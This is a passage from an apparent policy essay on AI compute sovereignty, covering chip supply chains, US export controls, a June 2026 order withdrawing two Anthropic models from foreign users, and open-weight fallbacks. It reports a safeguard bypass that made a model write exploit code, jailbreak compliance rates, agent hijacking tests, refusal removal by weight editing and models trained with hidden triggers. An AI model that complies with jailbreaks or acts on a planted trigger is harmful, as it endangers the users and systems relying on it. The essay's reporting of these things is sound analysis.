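# Hardware as the bottleneck for AI sovereignty: what a state or bloc must own to control its computing capacity

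## What AI computing capacity is made of, and what a state might own

AI sovereignty is the ability of a state, or of a bloc such as the European Union, to decide for itself how it obtains and uses artificial intelligence. It covers data, law, language and skills, but since 2022 many governments have concentrated on compute, the processing capacity for AI. Engineers measure compute by the number and speed of the chips, or by the electrical power they draw.

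AI computing capacity is used for training, the long computation that produces a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer queries or do work. Both run on accelerators, chips for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough accelerators can run the model.

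A government that fears dependence on foreigners can ask about model provenance (who trained the model, where, and on what data) or about who controls the chips. Some argue that the chips matter more, because a state can easily copy weights but not accelerators. Once it has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), nobody can take the copy back, but it still needs chips to run the model. With chips, it can run any model whose weights it can get, and might train its own. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a 2024 study of where cloud providers keep their GPUs, add that officials can observe, measure and restrict hardware in a way they cannot with data or algorithms.

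There are reasons to doubt that hardware is the bottleneck. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights, and owning chips does not help a state obtain them. Hardware needs can also fall. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points to OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) than xAI's Grok 4, which matches the larger model on several benchmarks thanks to careful selection of its training data. If small models keep matching larger ones, a state can do more with a modest stock of chips, and who trained a model and on what data will matter relatively more.

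People who make the first claim usually also claim that access to hardware is secure only if the state, or companies under its law, own certain things. The candidates include the building, the company that runs it, the chip, the factory and the machines inside the factory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and distinguishes two links a state can have to each element. A company headquartered in the country may supply it, or it may be produced on the country's territory. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but Switzerland hosts production of only one. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while Vietnam hosts production of four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither link on its own establishes that the government controls anything.

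### From chip design to running data centre

The first step in making an AI chip is design, done by a company that draws up the circuit and sells the finished product but usually owns no factory. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei share most of the rest.

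A lithography machine prints the circuit onto a silicon wafer, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. Chipmakers install them in factories called fabs. The dominant fab operator is TSMC of Taiwan, which according to Epoch AI produces about 90% of the world's chips made with advanced processes.

The processor needs memory close by, or it sits idle waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory placed beside the processor, and it is the most expensive component of an AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory dies (the individual pieces of silicon) into one accelerator. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, with a technique called CoWoS.

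In 2025, the supply of AI accelerators was limited mostly by advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than by fabs' capacity to make processor dies. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. Phones and ordinary computers used much of the remaining die supply. A state that built a fab but had no access to packaging and HBM could make processors but could not turn them into accelerators.

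After packaging, manufacturers mount the chips on boards, build the boards into servers and fit the servers into racks, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta dominate this assembly work. The racks then go to a data centre, a building with the cooling and networking to run them. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country by Stanford HAI's count. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* reports that about 75% of the 23 gigawatts of data centre capacity under construction worldwide in September 2025 was also in the United States.

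No single company dominates electricity supply. Electricity is local, so it is the one input that many states already govern. It also sets a hard limit on computing capacity. One accelerator at full load draws around 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

The last part is the operator, the company that runs the machines and either uses them or rents them out. The dominant operators are the American hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The owner of the building, the operator of the servers and the developer whose model runs on them may be separate companies from different countries, so a data centre often has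 more than one possible "owner".

### How export law reaches a chip made abroad

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending goods, software or technology abroad. The government can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system for AI chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) dates the bureau's limits on advanced chips for China and some other countries to 2022, and notes that they cover chips made with American inputs and technology.

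Ordinary American export law applies to goods that leave the United States, but most accelerators are made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to them. It covers a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The rule has several versions, each of which applies only to particular goods, destinations or buyers.

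Suppose a Chinese company designs an accelerator with American software and orders it from a fab in Taiwan, which deposits, etches and inspects its wafers with tools from American companies such as Applied Materials and KLA. Although the chip never enters the United States, it is a direct product of American technology, so the fab needs a US licence to ship it if US export controls cover the chip's specification or the buyer. Controls of this kind ended Huawei's access to TSMC, and Huawei's chips now come from a separate manufacturing chain.

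A government could own a fab on its own land, run by its own staff, and its chips could still be subject to foreign export law because of the tools the fab uses. Export rules also change. Epoch AI's overview lists broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022, a tightening in 2023, an extension in April 2025 and a partial loosening later that year. A data centre takes years to plan and fill, so a buyer under such rules cannot know which version will apply when the chips are ready.

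Some restricted chips also get past the controls. Kondi, writing for the research organisation C4ADS, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including university purchases and transshipment through Southeast Asia. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which is a large amount of hardware even at the low end. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a 2022 accelerator.)

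### Three levels of control

A single yes-or-no answer to "does this country have sovereign compute?" is not much use when the chain has so many steps. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, break the question into three:

1. How much AI compute stands on the country's territory?
2. What is the nationality of the companies that own the data centres?
3. What is the nationality of the companies that sell the accelerators inside?

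They then tested it on the public cloud, which any paying customer can rent. They covered nine providers, three from each of the main markets: Amazon, Google and Microsoft; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent; and the European companies Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. They counted cloud regions, which are clusters of large interconnected data centres. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 225 regions, and the 132 that had accelerators were spread across 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had hardware good enough for training, and the other nine had only chips suited to inference. Brazil was the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa was the only African one.

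Thirty-three countries qualify at the first level, and fewer do at each further level. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify at the second, interpreted as a domestic company operating a data centre on home soil, and American companies operate 87 of the AI-equipped regions worldwide, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Only the United States and China qualify at the third, Sherwood News reports.

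The census records whether a cloud region has AI accelerators but not how many, a limit spelled out in the 2024 forerunner. A region with a few hundred accelerators counts the same as one with a hundred thousand, and cloud providers treat the real numbers as highly confidential. The later census counted 27 AI-equipped regions in the EU and 26 in the United States, but this does not imply similar capacity. In the forerunner, China had more GPU regions than the United States, 27 to 22, but most of the Chinese regions relied on the V100, a chip from 2017, and none offered the H100. The method also leaves out private clusters, government supercomputers, and small local clouds that may matter a good deal domestically.

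*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate estimate for the second level by investment value, based on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI use. Domestic operators accounted for 11% of total value. These figures are rough because the data stop in the third quarter of 2024, coverage of China is thin, and projects worth 36% of the total have no identified operator.

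The operator's nationality matters even when the data centre is on home soil, because a state can claim jurisdiction over its own companies wherever they act, as well as over its own territory. American and Chinese law both compel companies to hand over data they hold abroad. A data centre run by a foreign company can therefore face orders from two governments at once, and which order prevails depends on enforcement power and the company's own decision. Richardson and colleagues point out that this gives the US government influence over machines already installed abroad, which export controls on new shipments do not.

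### Who has how much

In the most recent regional estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page uses customs records and production data to put 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, assumes roughly 5% for Europe, down from 6 or 7% in early 2025.

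Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. The Europe 2031 forecast, which uses Epoch AI's ownership data, gives about 11%, measured in gigawatts. Both figures can be right because they use different units.

To calculate H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Gigawatts measure only electricity input, which overstates the computing capacity of Chinese accelerators because they do less arithmetic per watt. If China has 11.5% of the world's AI power capacity and 5% of its computing capacity, Chinese-owned hardware delivers about 40% as much computation per watt as everyone else's.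 Gigawatts are the better unit for planning a grid, while H100-equivalents are better for estimating what a country can train or run, although they are based on rated peaks and real performance may be lower.

The 5% also leaves out smuggled chips and any foreign compute that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling is 660,000 H100-equivalents. That would add three or four percentage points, given a world total of 17 to 20 million, and close most of the gap between the 5% and the customs-based estimate of 10%. The match may be partly luck, since the two studies count different things.

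### What a stock of chips can do, and what happens when deliveries stop

Percentages give little sense of whether a given holding is enough for anything. A training run makes it concrete. Take one of 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations, very large by the standards of 2025. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so assume 40% utilisation, and give the run 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Each chip then contributes 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64×10⁶, or about 3.5×10²¹ operations, and

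5×10²⁶ ÷ 3.5×10²¹ ≈ 145,000 chips.

The accelerators would cost nearly $5 billion at the H100's release price of $34,000 each, and they would draw 145 megawatts at 1,000 watts each, excluding cooling. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the number of chips, and allowing 200 days for the run would halve it again.

A bloc with 5% of the world's compute, about Europe's share, would have around 855,000 H100-equivalents, based on Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million. That is enough for nearly six such runs at once. If its suppliers then stopped delivering, the bloc could still use the chips it had, but it would get no new ones while the world total kept growing. The Europe 2031 forecast puts current growth at about 2.2-fold a year, measured in power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports faster growth in computing capacity, 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, and Stanford HAI gives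 an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

| World growth per year | At the cut-off | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 5% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 2.6-fold | 5% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 3.3-fold | 5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Even in the mildest row, the bloc loses more than half its share in the first year. Growth may well slow (the Europe 2031 forecast is 1.25-fold a year by 2031), which would make the decline slower, but the bloc could still quickly lose a share built up over many years.

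"Access" to chips can mean either installed stock, the chips a state already has, or new supply, the chips it can still obtain. In the example, the installed stock after three years is still 855,000 H100-equivalents, less breakdowns, and the working chips can do everything they did on the first day. That is a comfortable position for supplying hospitals, tax offices and the armed forces with inference, and better algorithms would probably get more out of the same chips over time.

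A fixed stock of chips is a poor way to keep up with the leading developers. Hawkins and colleagues cite a historical doubling of frontier training compute about every six months, which is a factor of 64 in three years. If that pace continues, one frontier run would by then need over nine million H100s for 100 days, and the bloc's entire stock would take about three years to finish it. The chips would also be old by then. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

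Owning a data centre and the company that runs it protects a state's installed computing capacity, at least against an order to a foreign operator. It does not secure the supply of new hardware, which depends on chip designers, fabs, memory makers and makers of chipmaking machines, and on the governments that license them.

### Ownership or managed interdependence

Some writers treat owning hardware as a precondition for everything else. The Europe 2031 forecast argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to restrict a continent's access to models or infrastructure if it already owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. This is presumably because a bloc with its own capacity could carry on with other models, so a threat to cut it off would be less effective.

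On the other side, three reports that policy institutes published in early 2026 reject the attempt to own the whole chain. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a joint report of the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, call full ownership "structurally infeasible for almost any country". Their reason is that choke points sit in too many places at once, from minerals and energy to chips, networks and talent. They rate the EU's member states as leaders in every layer except compute hardware, which is of course the layer at issue here. What they recommend is "managed interdependence": a government maps its dependencies layer by layer, picks the ones it can realistically do something about, spreads its purchases over several suppliers and insists on technical standards that make switching possible. They also warn that sovereign projects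 can end as stranded public investment, a real danger with chips that age as fast as these. (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC are donors to Brookings, as the report discloses. It adds that donations did not influence the findings.)

Song, Tsukioka and colleagues define sovereignty as agency and choice in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Tony Blair Institute, 2026). They accept that a state needs some domestic compute for critical uses such as health care and national security, but think the requirement beyond that baseline is often overstated. They also count failure to use the best available systems as a threat to sovereignty. They are sceptical of some products that vendors sell as sovereign, because localised clouds and hardware bundles can give an appearance of control while deepening dependence. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026)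 treats dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable and offers middle powers four ways to live with it: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with the US or China, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries.

The argument that full sovereignty is infeasible for most states is strong, and nothing in the supply chain contradicts it, but it does not refute the claim that only ownership makes access secure. Both could be true, in which case most states would lack secure access whatever strategy they chose. *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, comes close to saying so. It finds full sovereignty infeasible for most nations and also observes that others can condition, restrict or revoke foreign access.

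The interdependence camp has to show that a supplier able to cut a country off would choose not to. Diversification is a weaker answer for accelerators than for most goods. A government that buys from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon has four suppliers, but all are American and depend on TSMC. Buying from all four protects it against trouble at one company, but hardly at all against a decision in Washington or a disaster in Taiwan. Specialisation looks more promising, because a country that makes something the others cannot do without can threaten to withhold it in return. It is harder to know in advance whether its government could carry out that threat.

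Ownership advocates also have gaps in their argument. "Own the compute" usually means owning data centres and the chips inside them, but the table above shows that this installed stock does little for a bloc's position after two or three years without deliveries. Advocates also have to explain why renting works so well for the companies at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from hyperscalers and other cloud providers, according to Epoch AI. Renting probably works for them because they and their main providers are American companies under one government, with contracts that American courts will enforce. A foreign ministry renting from the same providers has no such assurance.

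*Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, takes a position between the two. It argues for governing AI mainly through rules, standards and market leverage, backed by a deliberately small amount of hardware, above all compute that several states pool. The pool is meant to let a state leave a supplier if it has to. Its size depends on what the states want to fall back on. A training run like the one above takes 145,000 H100s for 100 days, while keeping essential services running on an existing model could take far fewer. The states would have to build the pool before a cut-off, because a bloc that started afterwards would have no accelerators to put in its data centres. Large AI data centres also have lead times of several years even in optimistic scenarios, according to the Europe 2031 forecast.

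## The June 2026 US order that cut foreigners off from two AI models

*Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reports that American export controls on AI mainly targeted chips and other hardware until June 2026. That month the Commerce Department applied them to two finished models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the American AI developer Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

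On 12 June 2026, the US ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its AI models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, including the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8.

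Two weeks later the department let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June it lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos 5 was less certain for foreign partners, because Anthropic was still talking to the government about extending it to them.

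### The stated reason and the legal basis

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could produce the exploit demonstration. If so, the order denied foreigners a capability they could get elsewhere, including from China. However, this account comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to play the finding down.

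While the order was in force, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company offered US agencies earlier access to future models so they could test them before release.

The department acted through an "is informed" letter, with which its Bureau of Industry and Security can tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for particular exports. It does not have to publish a new regulation first. The law firm analysis in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds:

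- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

A rule about Russian military intelligence does not easily justify an order that covers Canadians and Danes, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for it.

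A more basic doubt is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A user abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The United States had a control category for model weights, which the department was not enforcing and later repealed, but these users never received any weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export.

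Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a likely reply from the government, that access to a model might amount to a transfer of the technology because users can distill it. In distillation, a group of users puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains their own model on the answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the finished version that a computer runs. Engineers can do that with effort, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country, so it is hard to see why laborious extraction should matter for a model.

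This argument seems strong, but courts are slow. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the order ended a week later. The bureau's head told Congress in July that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). The government can also get a similar result without an order. On 26 June, at officials' request, another American developer released its new models to a small group of partners first. The wording of American export law therefore gives limited protection to a foreign government that relies on a hosted model.

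### How foreign governments reacted

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models" and added that it is "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The European Commission called the incident another example of why the EU needs technological autonomy, according to Jones's *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive* (2026). Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The Europe 2031 scenario had come out the day before, so people were already discussing the subject.

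Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* (2026) that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. Most of the evidence supports him. Americans lost access too, and a report about safeguards prompted the order. Anthropic was also in a domestic dispute with the US government. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms.

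But this should not reassure a foreign ministry much. A deliberate threat at least comes with a demand that the ministry can weigh. In June, foreign users, including those in allied countries, lost a service because of a dispute in Washington that did not involve their governments.

The practical damage was small. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), a commentary written while the order was in force, this was because other models could do most of the same work and European public administrations had not yet built leading American models deeply into their systems. The second reason will weaken as adoption grows.

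### Hosted access, downloaded weights and owned hardware

The order counts against the claim that chips matter more than provenance. A state with 100,000 accelerators of its own would have lost access to Fable 5 on the same evening as a state with none, because neither had the weights. The location of the servers also made no difference, since the order applied according to the user's nationality. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as from its own service.

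What owning chips changes is what a state can do next. Consider three positions.

A state that uses a model through its maker's servers loses the model as soon as the maker's government orders access cut off. In June such a state could switch to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, but both are American, and the department could have sent a similar letter about either. Switching also takes work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to find every internal tool and automated workflow that called the two models, reroute each one, and check whether the replacement met the same legal and validation requirements.

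A state that has downloaded a model's weights but owns few accelerators still has to rent chips to run the model for many people. It would most likely rent them from an American hyperscaler, and the US government can give that company orders. The state then depends on a cloud company instead of a developer. That is some improvement, because there are more cloud companies than frontier developers and a few are not American.

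A state that owns accelerators and has built its services to work with different models loses only the closed model. It can switch to the best available open-weight model, with somewhat worse results. If the foreign government also stops chip deliveries, the installed chips keep working but fall behind at the rates calculated earlier.

Only holding the best model's weights would have secured access to it in June; owning hardware did not. Hardware provides a fallback, and the value of that fallback depends on its cost and on the quality of the available weights.

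### How many accelerators a fallback needs

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the largest open-weight models. It has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Stored in 8 bits each, which is one byte, they fill 3,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes

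3,000 ÷ 80 = 37.5, or 38 chips.

Accelerators usually come eight to a server, so the practical minimum is five servers, or 40 chips. That leaves 200 gigabytes for the text the model is working on, which is tight. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 11 of them would hold the weights. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would halve the number of chips needed, usually with some loss of quality.

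Serving many people at once takes more chips, and the estimate needs assumptions about speed and usage. Models of this size typically use only a small part of their parameters for each token (a word or a piece of one). Suppose Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 100 billion. At two operations per parameter, a token costs 2×10¹¹ operations. An H100 can perform about 2×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, but generating text keeps it waiting for memory even more than training does, so assume it achieves 10% of that. Each chip then handles

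2×10¹⁴ ÷ 2×10¹¹ = 1,000 tokens a second.

If 100,000 public employees each ask 20 questions a day, and each question uses 2,500 tokens of input and output, they use 5 billion tokens a day. Over an eight-hour day, that averages 174,000 tokens a second. If peak use is twice the average, the service needs about 350 chips, which rounds up to nine copies of the model on 40 chips each. A small country can afford those 360 H100s, which would cost around $12 million at the release price, before servers, networking and electricity.

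Agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, need far more. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing institutes gave each model up to 100 million tokens for a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. That is up to 5 million tokens per hour of expert work. If each of the 100,000 employees handed two such hours of work a day to an agent, they would use up to a trillion tokens daily. Even if that use were spread evenly over 24 hours, it would take about 11,600 H100s, over 30 times as many as the question-and-answer service. Actual use would probably be lower, partly because agents reread a lot of text that servers can keep in a cache.

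Even 11,600 chips are under 2% of the 855,000 H100-equivalents that the bloc in the earlier example holds. Most individual states have much less capacity than a bloc. A fallback sized for answering questions would be far too small once a government's staff had come to rely on agents.

### Why it still matters who trained the model

The fallback can only be as good as the weights that somebody has published, and the best of those are mostly Chinese. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a detailed government evaluation of one such model, published in July. CAISI is the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran them on rented Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips, without using the developer's own service. They ran the American models through cloud services, with the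 outer layer of safeguards disabled so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
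| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Building attacks on a browser component (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

The Chinese model is about level on exam questions but well behind on long practical work. The widest gap to GPT-5.5 is on PortBench, whose problems CAISI has kept private, so no developer could have trained on them. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

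The US government gave cyber skills as its reason for restricting Fable and Mythos, so the gap in those skills is worth following. In the joint July test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. The most recent evaluation, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, tested it on new simulated networks with stronger defences. It did about as well as Mythos 5 on three of them, and neither model completed the hardest one.

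So a state with enough accelerators could download roughly the cyber capability that the United States had withheld in June, but only five months later, in November, when Anthropic had already moved on to stronger models. The institute estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and its December results suggest that the gap has broadly held. A tax office can tolerate that delay, but it is more serious for a team defending a power grid against attackers who use the newest models.

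Censorship is a further problem, and a state can avoid part of it by running the weights itself. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) put purely financial questions to eight models from Chinese providers and recorded 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts, or 0.08%. No other model in the study refused any question. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the drinks company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Some refusals depended on which company was hosting the model, so a refusal that seems to come from the weights can instead come from a filter on the developer's servers.

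Slanted answers are harder to remove than refusals. Hobbyists edit a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse, which is called abliteration. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that a bias about Taiwan remains afterwards. The bias can also depend on the script. On one benchmark the paper cites, Kimi K3 passes all ten questions on Taiwan's sovereignty in Traditional Chinese characters, which Taiwan uses, but only one in the Simplified characters used on the mainland. An official who tested the model in English, or in only one of the scripts, would miss this difference.

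Chinese models also differ a good deal in security, so a buyer would have to test each one separately. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. GLM-5.2 did much better on a related test. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it while it worked as an agent, although it was hijacked sooner than American models when CAISI developed attacks specifically against it.

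Hidden behaviour is the hardest risk to assess. A developer can train a model to act normally until it meets a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, and then do something harmful. Ordinary testing will not reveal this unless the tester happens to hit the trigger, and examining the weights cannot yet establish whether a model has one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which also wants public support for an American alternative, warns that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 covered capability, hijacking and refusals, so it provides no evidence for or against hidden triggers. A state that owns its hardware can limit the damage by keeping the model off outside networks and comparing its answers with those of unrelated models. Neither measure helps much if the model writes software that the state then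 installs elsewhere.

Finally, the supply of new weights could stop. As with chips, a state can keep the weights it already has, but the next release depends on a foreign company and its government. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, see no guarantee that Beijing will keep supporting open-weight models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both more open source and tighter monitoring of AI, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

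### Training a national model or importing a foreign one

If neither access to American models nor Chinese weights are reliable, a government might train its own model, and many are trying. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, counts 50 government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 whose method is public, 17 train from scratch, 19 adapt an existing open-weight model, and four do both. American companies supplied nearly two thirds of the known base models, Meta's Llama above all. Alibaba's Qwen has been gaining, and K2-Think, a flagship model of the United Arab Emirates, is built on it. A "national" model can therefore be based on foreign weights and inherit whatever is in them.

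*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the UK government's Foundation Model Taskforce, argues for going further. It starts from South Korea's steel industry, which the World Bank advised against building in 1969 because the country had no iron ore and Japan was already the most efficient producer. By 1981 the Bank was calling the Korean company POSCO the world's most efficient steelmaker. The essay proposes state-backed laboratories that extend the open-source frontier, as a fallback that is always available, while importing American AI remains the priority. A better fallback would also strengthen a government's bargaining position. The essay does not claim that Germany or Japan could catch up with the American frontier the way South Korea caught up in steel.

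Leicht makes the opposing case in *Import Imperatives*. He argues that middle powers lack the capital, energy, chips and talent to reach the frontier, and that a mediocre national champion can do real harm because it fails slowly. Ministers who have put a few hundred million into it will want to wait another year, and meanwhile they may push hospitals and companies to use an inferior product. He would instead seek agreements with several American developers and cloud companies, backed by the governments on both sides, to protect against rising prices and rationing of scarce capacity. He considers a complete cut-off a remote "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporter's credibility.

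Leicht wrote this before June, and the order is a problem for his argument. The US cut off access within months despite the risk to its credibility, and it did so because of a dispute about safeguards rather than as an act of coercion. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped, because the company had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. An agreement with the US government might have helped, but Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo drawing on a workshop held five days after the order, reports that many countries do not see Washington as a credible long-term partner. But the order lasted only 18 days and did little damage, so it is a weak argument for spending billions on a national model.

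The two sides agree on more than they appear to. Leicht accepts some secure domestic infrastructure for national security, and he would keep a company such as France's Mistral as a shared fallback for European allies. They disagree mainly about how much to spend on training, which depends on whether developers keep releasing good open-weight models. As long as they do, a national laboratory adds a model whose origins the government knows, which is valuable for defence and intelligence work but less so for ordinary administration. If they stop, the laboratory may be the only source of newer models that a foreign government cannot withhold.

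A government needs the hardware for running a model in either case, and it is much less expensive than the hardware for training one. The question-and-answer service needs 360 H100s, compared with 145,000 for the earlier training run. A government with a limited budget would do best to buy the inference chips first and share the cost of training with allies. It should start the training project before the supply of open weights ends, because a new laboratory would need years to assemble staff and chips, and its fallback model would grow more outdated during that time.

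## Chinese labs renting foreign chips, and the US rule of November 2026

Other governments might fall back on open-weight models from Chinese labs, but some of those labs train their models on hardware they rent abroad. US law bars Nvidia from selling its best accelerators to Chinese companies. Until November 2026, it generally let those companies use the same accelerators in other countries' data centres, as long as someone else owned the hardware.

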